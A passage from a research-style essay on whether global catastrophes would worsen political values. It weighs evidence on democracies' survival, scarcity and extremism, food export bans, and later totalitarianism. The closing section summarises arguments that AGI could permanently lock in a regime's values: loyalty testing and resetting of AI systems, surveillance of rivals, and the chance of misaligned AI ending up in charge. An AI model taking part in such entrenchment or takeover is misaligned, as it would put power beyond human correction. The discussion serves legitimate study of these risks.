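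They disagree with Toby Ord, who wrote that it was hard to see why New Zealand wouldn't keep most of its technology and institutions. A study from the 1980s had already questioned whether state control would be possible, or even appropriate, in a catastrophe.

### Counting survivors and measuring power

Even if several democracies survived, most survivors might live outside them. By V-Dem's count, only 26% of the world's people lived in democracies at the end of 2025, including 7% in liberal democracies. People in democracies would make up 41% of survivors if they were twice as likely to survive as everyone else, and 15% if they were half as likely. They would need to be nearly three times as likely to survive to become a majority.

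The islands affect this share more if the catastrophe is worse. The five that passed the calorie test have about 32 million people in total. If all of them survived and 700 million people survived elsewhere, the islanders would be about 4% of survivors. If only 20 million survived elsewhere, they would be more than 60%. OscarD's argument is therefore strongest in extreme cases and weak in a war that most of the world survives.

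Power depends on what the survivors can make and whom they can threaten. On the index of manufactured exports that Boyd and Wilson use, Australia scores 0.042 and China scores 1. By this rough measure, China could still make more than Australia if it kept only a twentieth of its industry. Warships and missiles could also outlast the countries that built them.

If North America and Europe were lost, democracies would therefore lose much more of their power than of their population. Democracies already have less economic power than they used to. Nord and colleagues' average of countries' democracy scores, weighted by the size of their economies, has fallen by more than 36% since 2000, to its lowest level in over 50 years. The United States is responsible for much of the latest drop, and in 2025 it lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. It is a weaker democracy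 now than when Beckstead wrote in 2015, but a war that destroyed it would still remove a large share of democracies' economic power.

OscarD and Beckstead could both be right, because several small democracies might survive well while democracies as a group became much weaker relative to authoritarian states.

### Whether small democracies could stay democratic

Even OscarD accepts that democracy might disappear at first in places like Australia and New Zealand, but expects people's memories of it to help bring it back. This outcome is much less reassuring than one in which elections continue throughout.

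Isolation might be easier for a democracy than for an autocracy. Jehn and colleagues cite research finding that societies with broad political participation and decentralised decisions tended to do better in the cold period that began in 536. More democratic islands also ran more effective border controls during COVID-19 and had fewer deaths. But Jehn and colleagues note that societies tend to become more authoritarian during and after crises, and they also cite Cuba, a one-party state that has coped with limited trade and shortages of fuel and fertiliser.

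Migration would also test Australia's institutions. Australia has about 26 million people and could feed another 85 million. If it took in that many, newcomers would outnumber the existing population by more than three to one. Letting them vote could change the country's politics, while denying them the vote would leave most people in Australia with no say in how it was governed. Australia could instead turn them away, but that would mean using force against starving people.

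Australia might instead send food abroad. Its surplus could cover Indonesia's whole shortfall and feed another 41 million people, but that wouldn't be enough to cover all of the Philippines' shortfall as well. Exports would give the Australian government a good deal of influence over its neighbours, and give those neighbours a reason to keep Australia's farms and ports working. Any stronger country would also see from the exports what it could gain by taking control.

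Australia could resist some threats, since it spends about three times as much on its armed forces as Indonesia. New Zealand spends much less, and Iceland had no military spending in Boyd and Wilson's data. A stronger country might not need to invade these places. If it controlled the only supply of diesel or spare parts, it could demand bases, food or a friendlier government in exchange.

### Pandemics and volcanic winters

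A country survives a pandemic well if it can keep the disease out or treat it. *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* gives its highest scores to the same three countries as the nuclear winter ranking: Australia (0.71 out of 1), New Zealand (0.64) and Iceland (0.58). Jehn and colleagues report that islands had about 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people during COVID-19, compared with 194 elsewhere.

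A pandemic wouldn't be concentrated in North America and Europe the way a war between NATO and Russia would. Many of the countries with the best health security scores are rich democracies in those regions, while many with the lowest scores are in Africa and the Middle East. But a country with a good score can still respond badly, as the United States did to COVID-19. Autocracies can also close their borders, and Jehn and colleagues cite China and Western Australia as places that limited the harm for long periods without being islands.

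A much deadlier disease could remove rich countries' advantage if workers stayed at home and industry stopped. Farmers who already use little fertiliser or machinery, many of them in poor countries, would keep more of their harvest. The effect on the share of survivors living in democracies would then depend on which poor countries did best. About 34% of people in sub-Saharan Africa live in democracies, compared with only 2% in South and Central Asia.

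A volcanic winter affects crops much as a nuclear winter does, but nobody chooses which countries are hit. *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* cites ice-core evidence that about 60% of large eruptions were in the Northern Hemisphere, so the Southern Hemisphere is often safer. Factories far from the volcano would keep running, and North America and Europe could use theirs to make food. They could also outbid poorer countries for the food on sale.

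Large eruptions can also disrupt the monsoons that farmers in South and South-East Asia depend on. Most people in both regions live under autocracies. A volcanic winter might therefore leave democracies with a larger share of survivors and power, mainly because so many poor people in other countries would have starved.

| Catastrophe | What most affects survival | Likely effect on democracies |
|---|---|---|
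| NATO–Russia war with nuclear winter | Distance from targets, hemisphere, spare food | Some small ones survive well; as a group they lose much of their power |
| Extreme pandemic, industry still running | Border control, health care, remoteness | Rich democracies have some advantage |
| Extreme pandemic, industry stopped | Local food, little need for imports | Unclear |
| Volcanic winter | Site of the eruption, monsoons, wealth | Rich democracies probably keep their power |

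### Who holds the backup supplies

Resilience could change all these patterns, because it would help whoever had prepared. Suppose two neighbours, a democracy and an autocracy, are equally powerful, and that a country would keep 90% of its people and industry through a catastrophe if it had prepared and 30% if it hadn't. They would stay equally powerful if both prepared or neither did, but if only the autocracy prepared, it would end up three times as strong as the democracy.

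Preparation that everyone shares would therefore tend to preserve the balance of power that the catastrophe left. It could even lower the proportion of survivors who live in democracies. Suppose 7 billion people survive a nuclear war, 22% of them in democracies. If only 10% then survived the famine, and southern food exporters did unusually well, 35% of those remaining might live in democracies, or 245 million people. If resilient foods instead kept 90% of people alive everywhere, the proportion would stay at 22%, but nearly 1.4 billion people would live in democracies.

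The better outcome for long-term values depends on who holds power as well as on the percentage. The 1.4 billion would include the people who run the north's surviving industry, courts and universities. But billions of people under autocratic governments would also survive, and those governments would keep much of their strength.

Preparation within a country can be just as uneven. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, recommend refuges that are isolated, self-sufficient and independent of conditions on the surface. The features that would protect people inside from the catastrophe would also protect a ruling group from everyone outside.

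Suppose that 10,000 officials and soldiers shelter in such a refuge while 90% of a country's 50 million people die. Their share of the population rises from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 500, and they may have the only working weapons, radios and fuel. This could happen in a democracy too, because the elected ministers might survive when most of the voters, judges and journalists who had kept them in check were dead.

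Preparations spread across many towns are harder for one group to control. Jehn and colleagues recommend decentralised stores of food and fuel, and local electricity grids that can run on their own. Decentralisation has a drawback, since a country also needs central coordination to ration scarce goods and send them where people need them most.

Published knowledge is easier to share than a stockpile. If one country learns how to turn a paper mill into a sugar factory, others can copy the method without leaving that country worse off. Boyd and Wilson recommend that New Zealand publish its risk assessments, rehearse its plans and tell people that solutions exist. But some countries could use the same instructions better than others. Making protein from bacteria requires chemical plants, which are mostly in the north, while some of the best waters for growing seaweed in a nuclear winter are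 around South-East Asia.

Jehn and colleagues suggest that Australia and New Zealand could store food and seeds for the rest of the world and coordinate the response to a catastrophe. This would put a large part of the world's backup capacity in two liberal democracies, but other countries would have to trust them to share it. A written agreement on who gets what might help, especially if some of the food were already stored in the countries that would need it.

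## What scarcity does to politics, and whether backup supplies prevent it

Nobody has seen what losing most of the world's food would do to politics, so the evidence comes from smaller shocks, such as banking crises, storms and civil wars, and from past plagues. Denkenberger is right only if hardship makes values worse and meeting people's basic needs prevents at least some of the damage. Researchers have studied hardship far more than relief, and their results conflict on both.

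### Banking crises and the Great Depression

Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015), in *Going to Extremes*, collected the results of 827 national elections in 20 rich democracies between 1870 and 2014 and looked at what happened after systemic banking crises. Far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30% on average in the five years after a crisis. That is a relative increase, so parties with 10% of the vote would end up with about 13%. Far-left parties didn't gain as much. (The far-right figures start in 1919, because the sources were too poor to classify earlier parties.)

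*The political aftermath of financial crises* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) reports that anti-government demonstrations almost triple after a financial crisis and violent riots double. Government majorities shrink and parliaments split into more parties, which makes it harder to govern just when a country needs quick decisions. Most of these effects fade within ten years.

Ordinary recessions had little or no political effect. Even very deep slumps didn't produce a similar swing to the far right without a banking crisis. Funke and colleagues suggest that voters see a banking crisis as the result of policy failures and favouritism, but may excuse a slump caused by an oil shock or a war. Bank bailouts are also very unpopular.

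This is a problem for Denkenberger's argument, because it suggests that becoming poorer isn't enough to push voters to the extremes. They may also need someone to blame. A volcanic eruption is nobody's fault, though voters could still blame their hunger on a government that bungled the rationing. After a nuclear war, survivors would already have an enemy to blame.

The Great Depression gives Denkenberger more support. De Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke, in *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s*, compared votes for right-wing extremists across countries and found that they rose as economies shrank. The vote depended on how much an economy had shrunk over several years, not only on its state at the time of the election. If the same is true of food shortages, backup supplies that ended a shortage sooner would help even if they came too late to prevent it.

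The effect was largest in countries that had recently become democracies, had lost the First World War, or had electoral systems that let small parties enter parliament easily. A shock that an old democracy survived could therefore ruin a new one. We can't tell from the Depression whether lost income alone would have been enough, because many of the worst-hit countries also had banking crises.

### Storms on islands

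It is hard to measure how economic crises affect politics because bad politics can also cause them. Storms avoid this problem because politicians don't control when they happen. *Storm Autocracies* (Rahman, Anbarci and Ulubaşoğlu, 2022) studied island countries between 1950 and 2020, since a large storm can affect most of a small island. It compared changes in democracy on islands after storms with changes on islands that had none, allowing for each country's long-term trend.

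In one study of island countries, a year with a major storm lowered the next year's democracy score by about 0.7 points on a scale from −10 (full autocracy) to 10 (full democracy). The study found no such effect in continental countries, where a storm usually hits only part of the territory.

The damage on the islands lasted six or seven years, but storms often return before then, so a temporary effect can become a lasting one. Rahman and colleagues think this helps to explain why countries such as Haiti and Fiji have stayed relatively authoritarian.

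One of their results fits Denkenberger's argument particularly well. Across all countries, democracy scores fell further when storms left a larger share of the population homeless, but the share killed made no clear difference. This suggests that survivors' unmet needs do more political harm than the deaths. However, the estimate for deaths is very imprecise, and the homelessness figures may be less reliable in some countries than in others.

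Researchers at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation also report that natural disasters make democratic backsliding 1.5 times more likely, mainly because governments take emergency powers that are hard to reverse.

Other researchers have found the opposite. Markus Brückner and Antonio Ciccone, whom Rahman and colleagues cite, found that democracy scores in sub-Saharan Africa rose after poor rainfall cut people's incomes. One explanation is that people with less to lose are more willing to revolt. The 1985 Mexico City earthquake led to a protest movement, and earthquakes and floods in Nicaragua contributed to the fall of the dictator Anastasio Somoza.

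These findings are compatible if disasters threaten whoever is in power. A democratic government might respond by restricting freedoms, while a weak dictatorship might fall. In that case, scarcity wouldn't always make politics worse.

### War and cooperation

Denkenberger expects people who fight over scarce resources to end up with worse values. The evidence from war survivors is more mixed. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed data from 16 studies that compared people who had experienced more and less violence in wars, including civil wars in Sierra Leone, Uganda, Burundi, Nepal and Tajikistan.

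On average, people who had experienced more violence were slightly more cooperative afterwards. They scored 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations higher on a combined measure of cooperation and civic activity. They were more likely to take on leadership roles in their communities and more generous in experimental games, but no more trusting.

Sierra Leone is the best-studied case. In one survey, 44% of respondents said the civil war had killed a member of their household. People from households that had directly experienced violence were 6.5 percentage points more likely to attend community meetings than people from other households, and 2.6 points more likely to vote.

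But people seem to extend this extra generosity only to their own group. In the games, exposure to violence raised cooperation with members of the same group by about 0.25 standard deviations, but with outsiders by only 0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Few of the studies tested behaviour towards outsiders, so Bauer and colleagues call this difference somewhat speculative.

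In two experiments in Sierra Leone, people who had experienced more violence were more generous to their own group but not to outsiders. In the first, run eight years after the violence, villagers divided rewards between themselves and an anonymous partner. Direct victims were 23 percentage points less selfish than non-victims when the partner came from their own village, but no less selfish when the partner came from a distant one. In the second, young footballers who had experienced more violence gave more to their teammates but not to their opponents. They also received more yellow and red cards.

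This pattern could help people survive a catastrophe and still make the world more dangerous. Villagers who trust each other can share tools and guard their crops. But feeding everyone in a nuclear winter would also require countries to trade with each other, possibly with recent enemies, and greater loyalty to one's own side doesn't make that easier.

Whether conflict unites or divides people depends on who they think is on their side. Bauer and colleagues suggest that an attack from abroad might unite a whole nation, while a civil war might harden divisions within it. In Tajikistan, where neighbours had often fought each other, victims of violence trusted people from their own village less. A worldwide famine could unite people within a country or divide them, depending on whether countries or neighbours were fighting over the food.

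This research also has a serious gap, because all the studies compare people within a society that had been at war. Researchers cannot observe what Sierra Leone, for example, would have been like without its war. If a war reduced cooperation by 10 points among most people but by only 8 among its direct victims, the comparison would show that victims were 2 points more cooperative, even though the war had made everyone less so.

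### The Black Death and later pandemics

The Black Death, the only well-studied case in which a large share of a population died, shows that mass death can make people turn on a minority. It killed between about a third and a half of Europeans from 1347 to 1351. In hundreds of towns, people accused Jews of poisoning wells and murdered them or drove them out.

Yet the economists Remi Jedwab, Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama found that European towns with higher death rates were less likely to persecute Jews. They argue that a town that had lost many people needed the skills and loans that Jews provided. Self-interest protected minorities in some places, but it wouldn't protect a minority that survivors saw only as extra mouths to feed.

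The long-term effects on support for the Nazis also went in both directions. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found that German towns where people had murdered Jews during the plague gave more support to the Nazis in the 1920s, almost 600 years later. But Daniel Gingerich and Jan Vogler found that the parts of Germany where the plague had killed the most people gave the Nazis fewer votes in 1930 and 1932. They argue that the shortage of workers weakened serfdom in those places and led to more inclusive local government.

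These results are compatible, because one is about how people treated a minority during the plague and the other is about how many people died. They show how hard it would be to predict a catastrophe's political effect from its death toll.

We can learn less from recent pandemics. Damien Bol and colleagues surveyed people in 15 Western European countries in March and April 2020 and found that trust in government rose just after lockdowns began. In many countries the increase soon faded. The 1918 influenza may have done more lasting harm. Arnstein Aassve and colleagues found that, decades after the pandemic, trust was lower among Americans whose families had come from countries with more influenza deaths. Nobody knows whether a pandemic with a far higher death rate would unite people, as the first weeks of COVID-19 seem to have done, or make them afraid of one another.

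### When governments cut support or provide it

The closest thing to a test of whether relief prevents political damage comes from Germany, where the government withdrew support during the Depression. Heinrich Brüning, chancellor from March 1930 to May 1932, cut public spending and raised taxes by emergency decree. The Nazis' share of the vote rose from just over 2% in 1928 to 38% by mid-1932.

*Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) examined four elections between 1930 and 1933 in about a thousand districts and a hundred cities. The Nazis did better in places with deeper spending cuts and larger tax rises. According to VoxEU's summary of the research, *Fiscal austerity and the rise of the Nazis*, a one-standard-deviation increase in austerity raised the Nazi vote share by two to five percentage points.

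Places with deeper cuts might simply have had worse economies, so Galofré-Vilà and colleagues compared neighbouring districts on opposite sides of state borders, where economic conditions were similar but state budgets differed. They still found a link between the cuts and the Nazi vote. They also found that death rates were higher where health spending had fallen more, and that Nazi support rose more in those places too.

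This is good evidence that two places can face a similar shock and end up with different politics because one gives its people less support. It favours Denkenberger's position. One important reservation is that the poorest people and the unemployed tended to turn to the Communists, while the Nazis seem to have done better among people who were slightly better off and had more to lose from the cuts and tax rises.

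A former shopkeeper living on emergency rations would survive, but would still have lost their shop, savings and social position. If people turn to extremists because of losses like these, meeting basic needs would prevent only part of the political damage. Backup power and fuel might prevent more of this damage than emergency food, because they would let more people keep their jobs.

Evidence from the islands is less encouraging. Rahman and colleagues argue that relief is part of how storms lead to autocracy. In their model, people will rebel if the government doesn't help them after a storm, so it provides relief and restricts political rights at the same time. People put up with the restrictions because they need the relief.

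Their main historical example is Rafael Trujillo, who became president of the Dominican Republic in 1930. A hurricane killed 2,000 people in the capital less than four weeks later. Trujillo acted quickly to help the survivors, and congress suspended constitutional guarantees and gave him the power to raise money and distribute supplies. Martial law lasted until 1934, by which time he had silenced all opposition or driven it underground.

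Statistics also show that people on islands had fewer political rights in years when the islands received more disaster aid. Mehmet Ulubaşoğlu, one of the researchers, says in Deakin University's *Disaster aid helps fund rise of 'storm autocrats' in island nations* that a government providing people with this support "effectively buys a social license to oppress them".

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Worse storms bring more aid and may also bring more repression, but the comparison between aid and political rights doesn't control for the storm's severity. Ordinary development aid was associated with more political rights, perhaps because donors attach conditions to it. So any harm probably depends less on aid itself than on who hands it out and what they can demand in return.

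The clearest example of support that reduced violence is an Indian programme that guarantees rural households up to 100 days of paid work a year. Before it began, poor monsoons led to more conflict by lowering people's incomes. The economist Thiemo Fetzer found that the programme weakened this link and reduced conflict overall. It gave people something to fall back on in a bad year, as resilience is meant to do after a catastrophe.

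By contrast, Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian found that American food aid made civil conflicts more frequent and longer in the countries that received it. Armed groups can steal a shipment of grain, and a government can withhold it from its opponents, but a legal right to paid work is harder to take away. These studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but together they suggest that people should know in advance what they are entitled to, and that no single official should be able to revoke it. Such guarantees would be much harder to keep in a catastrophe.

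### Why countries ban food exports

Domestic relief won't be enough if a country can't get food from abroad. Denkenberger hopes resilient foods would keep trade going, but that depends on what each government expects the others to do.

Suppose two countries each depend partly on supplies from the other, and each government must decide whether to allow or ban exports. The table uses invented numbers to show the share of the first country's people who would have enough to eat. The second country faces the same choice with the same numbers.

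| First country | Second country | Fed without resilient foods | Fed with resilient foods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows exports | Allows exports | 60% | 100% |
| Bans exports | Allows exports | 80% | 80% |
| Allows exports | Bans exports | 40% | 50% |
| Bans exports | Bans exports | 50% | 70% |

Without resilient foods, the first country does better by banning exports whatever its neighbour does. A ban lets it feed 80% of its people instead of 60% if the neighbour allows exports, and 50% instead of 40% if the neighbour bans them. The neighbour faces the same choice, so both ban exports and each feeds only half its people. Each would feed 60% if both allowed exports, but a country that allowed them alone would feed only 40%.

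With resilient foods, the choice becomes an assurance game, because an export ban would cut a country off from materials it needs to make those foods. On these numbers, a government should allow exports if it thinks its neighbour is more than 50% likely to do the same.

Stored food could lower that threshold. A country is worst off if it keeps exporting and its neighbour stops. Suppose a few months' reserves would let it feed 65% of its people in that situation instead of 50%, while the other figures stay the same. It should then allow exports if there is more than a 20% chance that its neighbour will too. A reserve far too small to last through a nuclear winter could still help by making it less risky to trust other countries.

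Countries may not trade food even when the world has enough, though. In 2007 and 2008 the world price of rice roughly tripled within months, even though the rice harvest hadn't failed worldwide. India restricted exports to keep rice cheap at home, and Vietnam and other exporters followed. Importers such as the Philippines rushed to buy what was left. The economists Will Martin and Kym Anderson estimated that governments' attempts to shield their own markets caused about 45% of the price rise.

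None of these exporters was facing starvation. They banned exports because voters and city dwellers dislike expensive food. Governments have continued to ban exports since. Russia banned wheat exports in 2010 after a drought, and India banned exports of wheat in 2022 and of ordinary white rice in 2023. If governments ban exports when there is enough food, they would be under much greater pressure to do so in a nuclear winter, even if experts assured them that there was enough for everyone.

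The end of the rice crisis is more encouraging. Prices began to fall after Japan indicated that it might sell rice from its large reserves, before much of that rice had shipped. New harvests and the easing of some bans also helped, but the timing suggests that a visible backup supply can calm a market by changing what people expect.

Trade alone would not save most people in a nuclear winter, because the 90% death rate that Denkenberger and colleagues cite already assumes that trade continues. Morgan Rivers, Denkenberger and others later modelled the food supply after a loss of sunlight and concluded that continued trade, together with rapid changes in how people produce and use food, could greatly reduce famine.

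Such models can show that cooperation would be worthwhile, but not that governments would cooperate, because the modellers choose whether trade continues. In a real catastrophe, each government would have to make that choice within weeks, with poor information about its own harvest and worse information about other countries' harvests, and possibly while at war with some of its trading partners.

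### From storms and slumps to a global catastrophe

Applying any of this evidence to a nuclear winter means extrapolating far beyond it. Rahman and colleagues found that democracy scores fell by about 0.05 points for each additional 1% of the population that a storm left homeless. Extrapolated linearly, making everyone homeless would lower the score by 5 points, or a quarter of the scale, but there is no reason to expect the effect to be linear. Island governments can borrow money, import food and ask for foreign help after a storm, whereas in a global catastrophe there might be nobody left to provide these.

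The effect could be much larger than that, because a state that can't feed its soldiers or pay its police may collapse. It could also be smaller, or go in the other direction, since a government that loses control of its territory can't run a dictatorship there, and survivors might organise themselves in ways these studies couldn't have covered. The research on banking crises applies even less, because it covers only rich democracies, nearly all of which kept holding elections.

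The studies also cover short periods. The effects of banking crises mostly fade within a decade, and those of storms within seven years. Greater cooperation after wars shows no sign of fading, but most of those studies followed people for less than 15 years. Only the research on the Black Death finds effects lasting centuries, and we can't infer from it how likely such effects are, because researchers look for the traces that survived.

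For the first years after a catastrophe, the evidence moderately supports Denkenberger's argument. Scarcity often helps rulers who want more power and parties that blame outsiders, although it sometimes weakens dictators. Aid can reduce the damage if people can rely on getting it, but emergency relief can also strengthen whoever controls it. These studies give almost no guidance on what happens to values over centuries.

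However, a political change doesn't have to last for centuries to matter if it comes at the wrong moment. In March 1933 the Nazis and their nationalist allies together won about 52% of the vote. An early version of the Galofré-Vilà paper suggested that they might not have reached a majority if Brüning and his successors had cut less, and a fall of two to five percentage points would have been enough to deny them one. Hitler was already chancellor by then and might have taken full power anyway. But within months the Nazis were the only legal party, and German voters could no longer vote them out.

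## How global totalitarianism or advanced AI could make worse values permanent

How much a decline in values matters to the far future depends mostly on how long it lasts. The Nazi dictatorship lasted twelve years before military defeat ended it. If civilisation survives for a million years, a century in which life is only half as good as it might have been reduces the total value of those years by 0.005%. That century would be dreadful to live through, but it would barely affect the long-term future unless something made the decline permanent before people could reverse it.

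OscarD expects democracy and decent values to come back after a collapse. In an April 2026 comment on OscarD's post, Denkenberger replied that before then the world might become more vulnerable to global totalitarianism, which could last for ever. Denkenberger added that people might also build AGI while their values were still worse than usual, and the AGI could keep those values in place.

### Why totalitarian regimes haven't lasted

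The economist Bryan Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by luck. In extracts from his chapter *The Totalitarian Threat*, which he posted on Econlib (2005), he points out that the main regimes of the twentieth century ended or softened fairly quickly. Hitler lost a war, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China's government let people live relatively normal lives again after Mao's death. Such regimes pose little threat to the long-term future if they are bound to fail, but if they failed by accident, later dictators could learn from their mistakes.

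Caplan thinks a totalitarian state can last only if it solves the problem of succession, and that this is hard while freer countries exist. To keep up with those countries, the state has to expose its future leaders to demoralising ideas from outside. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) summarises him as arguing that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people elsewhere were obviously "richer and happier". A regime can cut itself off, but it then falls behind its rivals. North Korea roughly fits this account. The Kim family has ruled for more than 75 years by keeping most outside influences away, and the country is far poorer than South Korea.

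A regime that ruled the whole world wouldn't face this dilemma. Its officials would have no freer country to envy, and no rival could overtake it. Caplan therefore thinks the great political danger is any move towards world government, and the great technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession.

Longer lives for dictators might matter less than Caplan suggests. Finnveden and his co-authors cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, which suggests that most dictators lose power in other ways. But the average dictator doesn't run a totalitarian state, and Sandberg's result doesn't address Caplan's point about outside rivals.

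Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand, according to Econlib (2008). 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* gives a figure below 1%, based on "a highly simplified calculation". The two aren't strictly comparable, because 80,000 Hours also considers a regime that controls one large country indefinitely without ruling the world. Both figures are little more than informed guesses, and neither isolates how much a catastrophe would add to the risk.

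### From a catastrophe to a world regime

A commenter asked Denkenberger why a global totalitarian regime would be more likely after a collapse than it is now. The commenter argued that ruling the whole world takes advanced technology and a highly organised society, so people would first have to regain most of what they had lost.

Denkenberger replied that they might be, but that he had meant a catastrophe without a collapse, as in his Second World War example. This answers the objection about technology. The commenter still found it hard to see how a nuclear war or pandemic that didn't cause a collapse would produce a totalitarian world government rather than dictatorships in particular countries.

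Nearly all the evidence on scarcity is about politics within countries. 80,000 Hours breaks the path to lasting global totalitarianism into steps: a totalitarian regime has to arise, come to dominate much of the world, and then entrench itself. Hungry voters and emergency powers could help such a regime arise, but they do much less to explain how one government would defeat or absorb all the others. The Mongols ruled about 30% of the world's people at their height, and the British Empire about 25%. Communist governments ruled about a third in the mid-1980s, but they were never a single regime.

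Suppose, with invented numbers, that a totalitarian regime has a 20% chance of arising in a major power, a 5% chance of then dominating the world, and a 20% chance of then lasting indefinitely. The overall chance of all three is 0.2%. It rises to 0.4% if a catastrophe doubles only the chance that the regime arises, and to 1.6% if the catastrophe doubles all three chances. The size of the increase therefore depends heavily on whether the catastrophe also makes world domination easier.

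A catastrophe could lead to global totalitarianism by destroying some great powers and sparing another. A war that ruined both the United States and Russia would remove two of the states most able to resist a third. But the war could also wreck the ships, factories and communications needed to rule distant countries. A pandemic seems less likely to leave one country dominant, unless that country had a vaccine or far better protection than the rest.

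World government could also come about by consent. Survivors of a nuclear war would have good reasons to want an authority strong enough to prevent another one, but Caplan warns that turning to world government to manage catastrophic risks could prepare the way for totalitarianism. *The Time of Perils* (2025) finds that several prominent theories of international relations predict some world system of governance if humanity avoids extinction, and that such a system would significantly reduce extinction risk. The system it describes is looser than the government Caplan fears, consisting of institutions and norms that settle disputes and make great powers compete less over security.

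Such a system could make extinction less likely and permanent totalitarianism more likely. 80,000 Hours accepts that both effects are possible and says it doesn't know how to weigh them against each other. Resilience might make the choice a little easier, because a country that can feed its own people through a nuclear winter has less reason to hand emergency powers to anyone else.

### How AI could stop values from changing

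Until a few years ago, the case for permanent lock-in through AI was thin. The Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* describes the blog's own earlier account as "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that it relied partly on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman then developed the argument at length in *AGI and Lock-in*, where they argue that AGI would make it technically feasible for an institution to pursue the same goals for at least millions of years. The institution would have to store its goals without loss, act on them faithfully, and keep anyone else from overthrowing it.

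Written rules preserve goals poorly. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a technology they never imagined. An AI system that understood the goals of a regime's founders in detail could answer such questions, and later officials could start a fresh copy whenever a hard case came up.

Computers can also keep the stored system free of errors by comparing copies. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of corruption, a majority vote among three copies would be wrong about 1 time in 3,400, and a vote among five about 1 time in 100,000. Keeping the copies on different continents prevents a single earthquake or fire from damaging several at once.

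Acting on the goals is harder because human officials also want other things, such as status or safety. A coup usually needs the army or the security forces to join it or stand aside. AI systems could replace the officials and soldiers. The institution could test each system in thousands of simulated situations, including ones that would tempt a disloyal system to rebel, and reset it to an earlier state if it began to change.

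Some change in goals might be unavoidable, because a system that acts in the world has to keep learning about it, and what it learns could alter its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest asking several fresh copies of the system to judge any important decision and following the majority. If certain arguments kept changing the systems' goals, the institution could shield them from those arguments. In the extreme, it could ban philosophy or halt technological progress so that it never had to apply its original goals to a new situation.

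Finally, the institution would need no serious rivals. If it already dominated the world's economy and armed forces, it could build enough loyal AI systems to watch everyone else. It would only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a comparable power, or leaving to settle space on their own. It would survive even a few years without sunlight if it had other sources of energy.

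In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes a version with less concentrated power, in which two countries sign a treaty and build it into all their military and police AI. Provided each country could check the other's systems, the treaty might bind both indefinitely, although neither ruled the other.

Finnveden and his co-authors think the arguments about storage and rivals are solid, but they are less sure that anyone could keep AI systems loyal. Nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI reliably do what its designers intend. They think a dominant institution would face an easier form of this problem, since human-level systems would be enough and it could use slow, expensive methods to check them. If nobody solves the problem, they think misaligned AI systems are more likely to end up in charge than ordinary human politics is to continue.

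### Whether the effects would fade

Many people who care about the far future assume that the effects of nearly everything done today will fade over thousands of years, and that extinction is the one exception. If they are right, the last step of Denkenberger's argument fails. MacAskill replies to them in his essay, starting with their claim about extinction.

Human extinction wouldn't necessarily leave our part of the universe empty. An engineered pandemic, the catastrophe most likely to kill the last human survivors, might well leave most other mammals alive. If they survived, MacAskill thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle here. If both chances are 50%, there is only a 25% chance that our part of the universe stays empty, so someone who expected the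 replacements to be as good as humanity would have to cut the value they place on preventing extinction by about 75%.

The two 50% figures are guesses about things nobody has observed, but the argument is still a problem for people who say that only extinction has predictable long-term effects. To count extinction as a full loss, they have to judge that human civilisation would be better than whatever replaced it. If they can make that judgement, they can't easily refuse to compare one human civilisation with another.

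MacAskill also explains why values could change little in the future even though they changed a great deal in the past, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably for a while and then settles. Values have kept changing partly because people die, can't fully control what their children believe, and face new technologies and foreign rivals. Advanced technology could remove each of these causes. Rulers might live indefinitely, or design both AI systems and children to share their outlook. In that case a dictator might not need surveillance or terror, because the population would sincerely approve of the regime.

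None of this has to be available when a regime takes power. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that is secure for 10 years uses them to secure the next 20, then uses those to secure another 40. If the government has a 10% chance of falling in the first period, and that chance halves in each later period, its chance of lasting forever is about 81%. If the chance stays at 10%, the government will certainly fall eventually, although lengthening periods could delay this for a very long time.

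A catastrophe could therefore matter even if it struck decades before AGI. A dictatorship that came to power during a famine would only need to hold on until AI could make its position permanent. The same reasoning applies to good institutions. MacAskill suggests that the American Founding Fathers might have shaped the very long-term future, if the Constitution's liberal ideas survive until the United States builds superintelligence and then become part of a lasting world order.

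MacAskill thinks events this century will reduce the expected variance in the value of the future by about a third, mostly through changes other than extinction or an AI takeover. This is a strong claim, but about two-thirds of the variance would remain, so even on his view, a bad political turn this century might well be reversible.

### The main doubts

Finnveden and his co-authors acknowledge that showing lock-in is possible doesn't show that anyone would choose it. Perhaps almost nobody would build an institution that could never change its values. People who thought for long enough might also arrive at similar values wherever they started, in which case a temporary decline would make little difference. But they could only do so if powerful people allowed it, and a regime afraid of losing its values would have a reason not to.

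MacAskill expects some rulers to try to make their values permanent, because rulers have often tried before. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. MacAskill's English example supports him less well, because Mary I burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Mass, but Elizabeth I banned the Mass a few years later. Successors often undo rulers' efforts to entrench their beliefs. Whether AI would change this depends on how well it solves the problem of succession, which is the least certain part of the technical argument.

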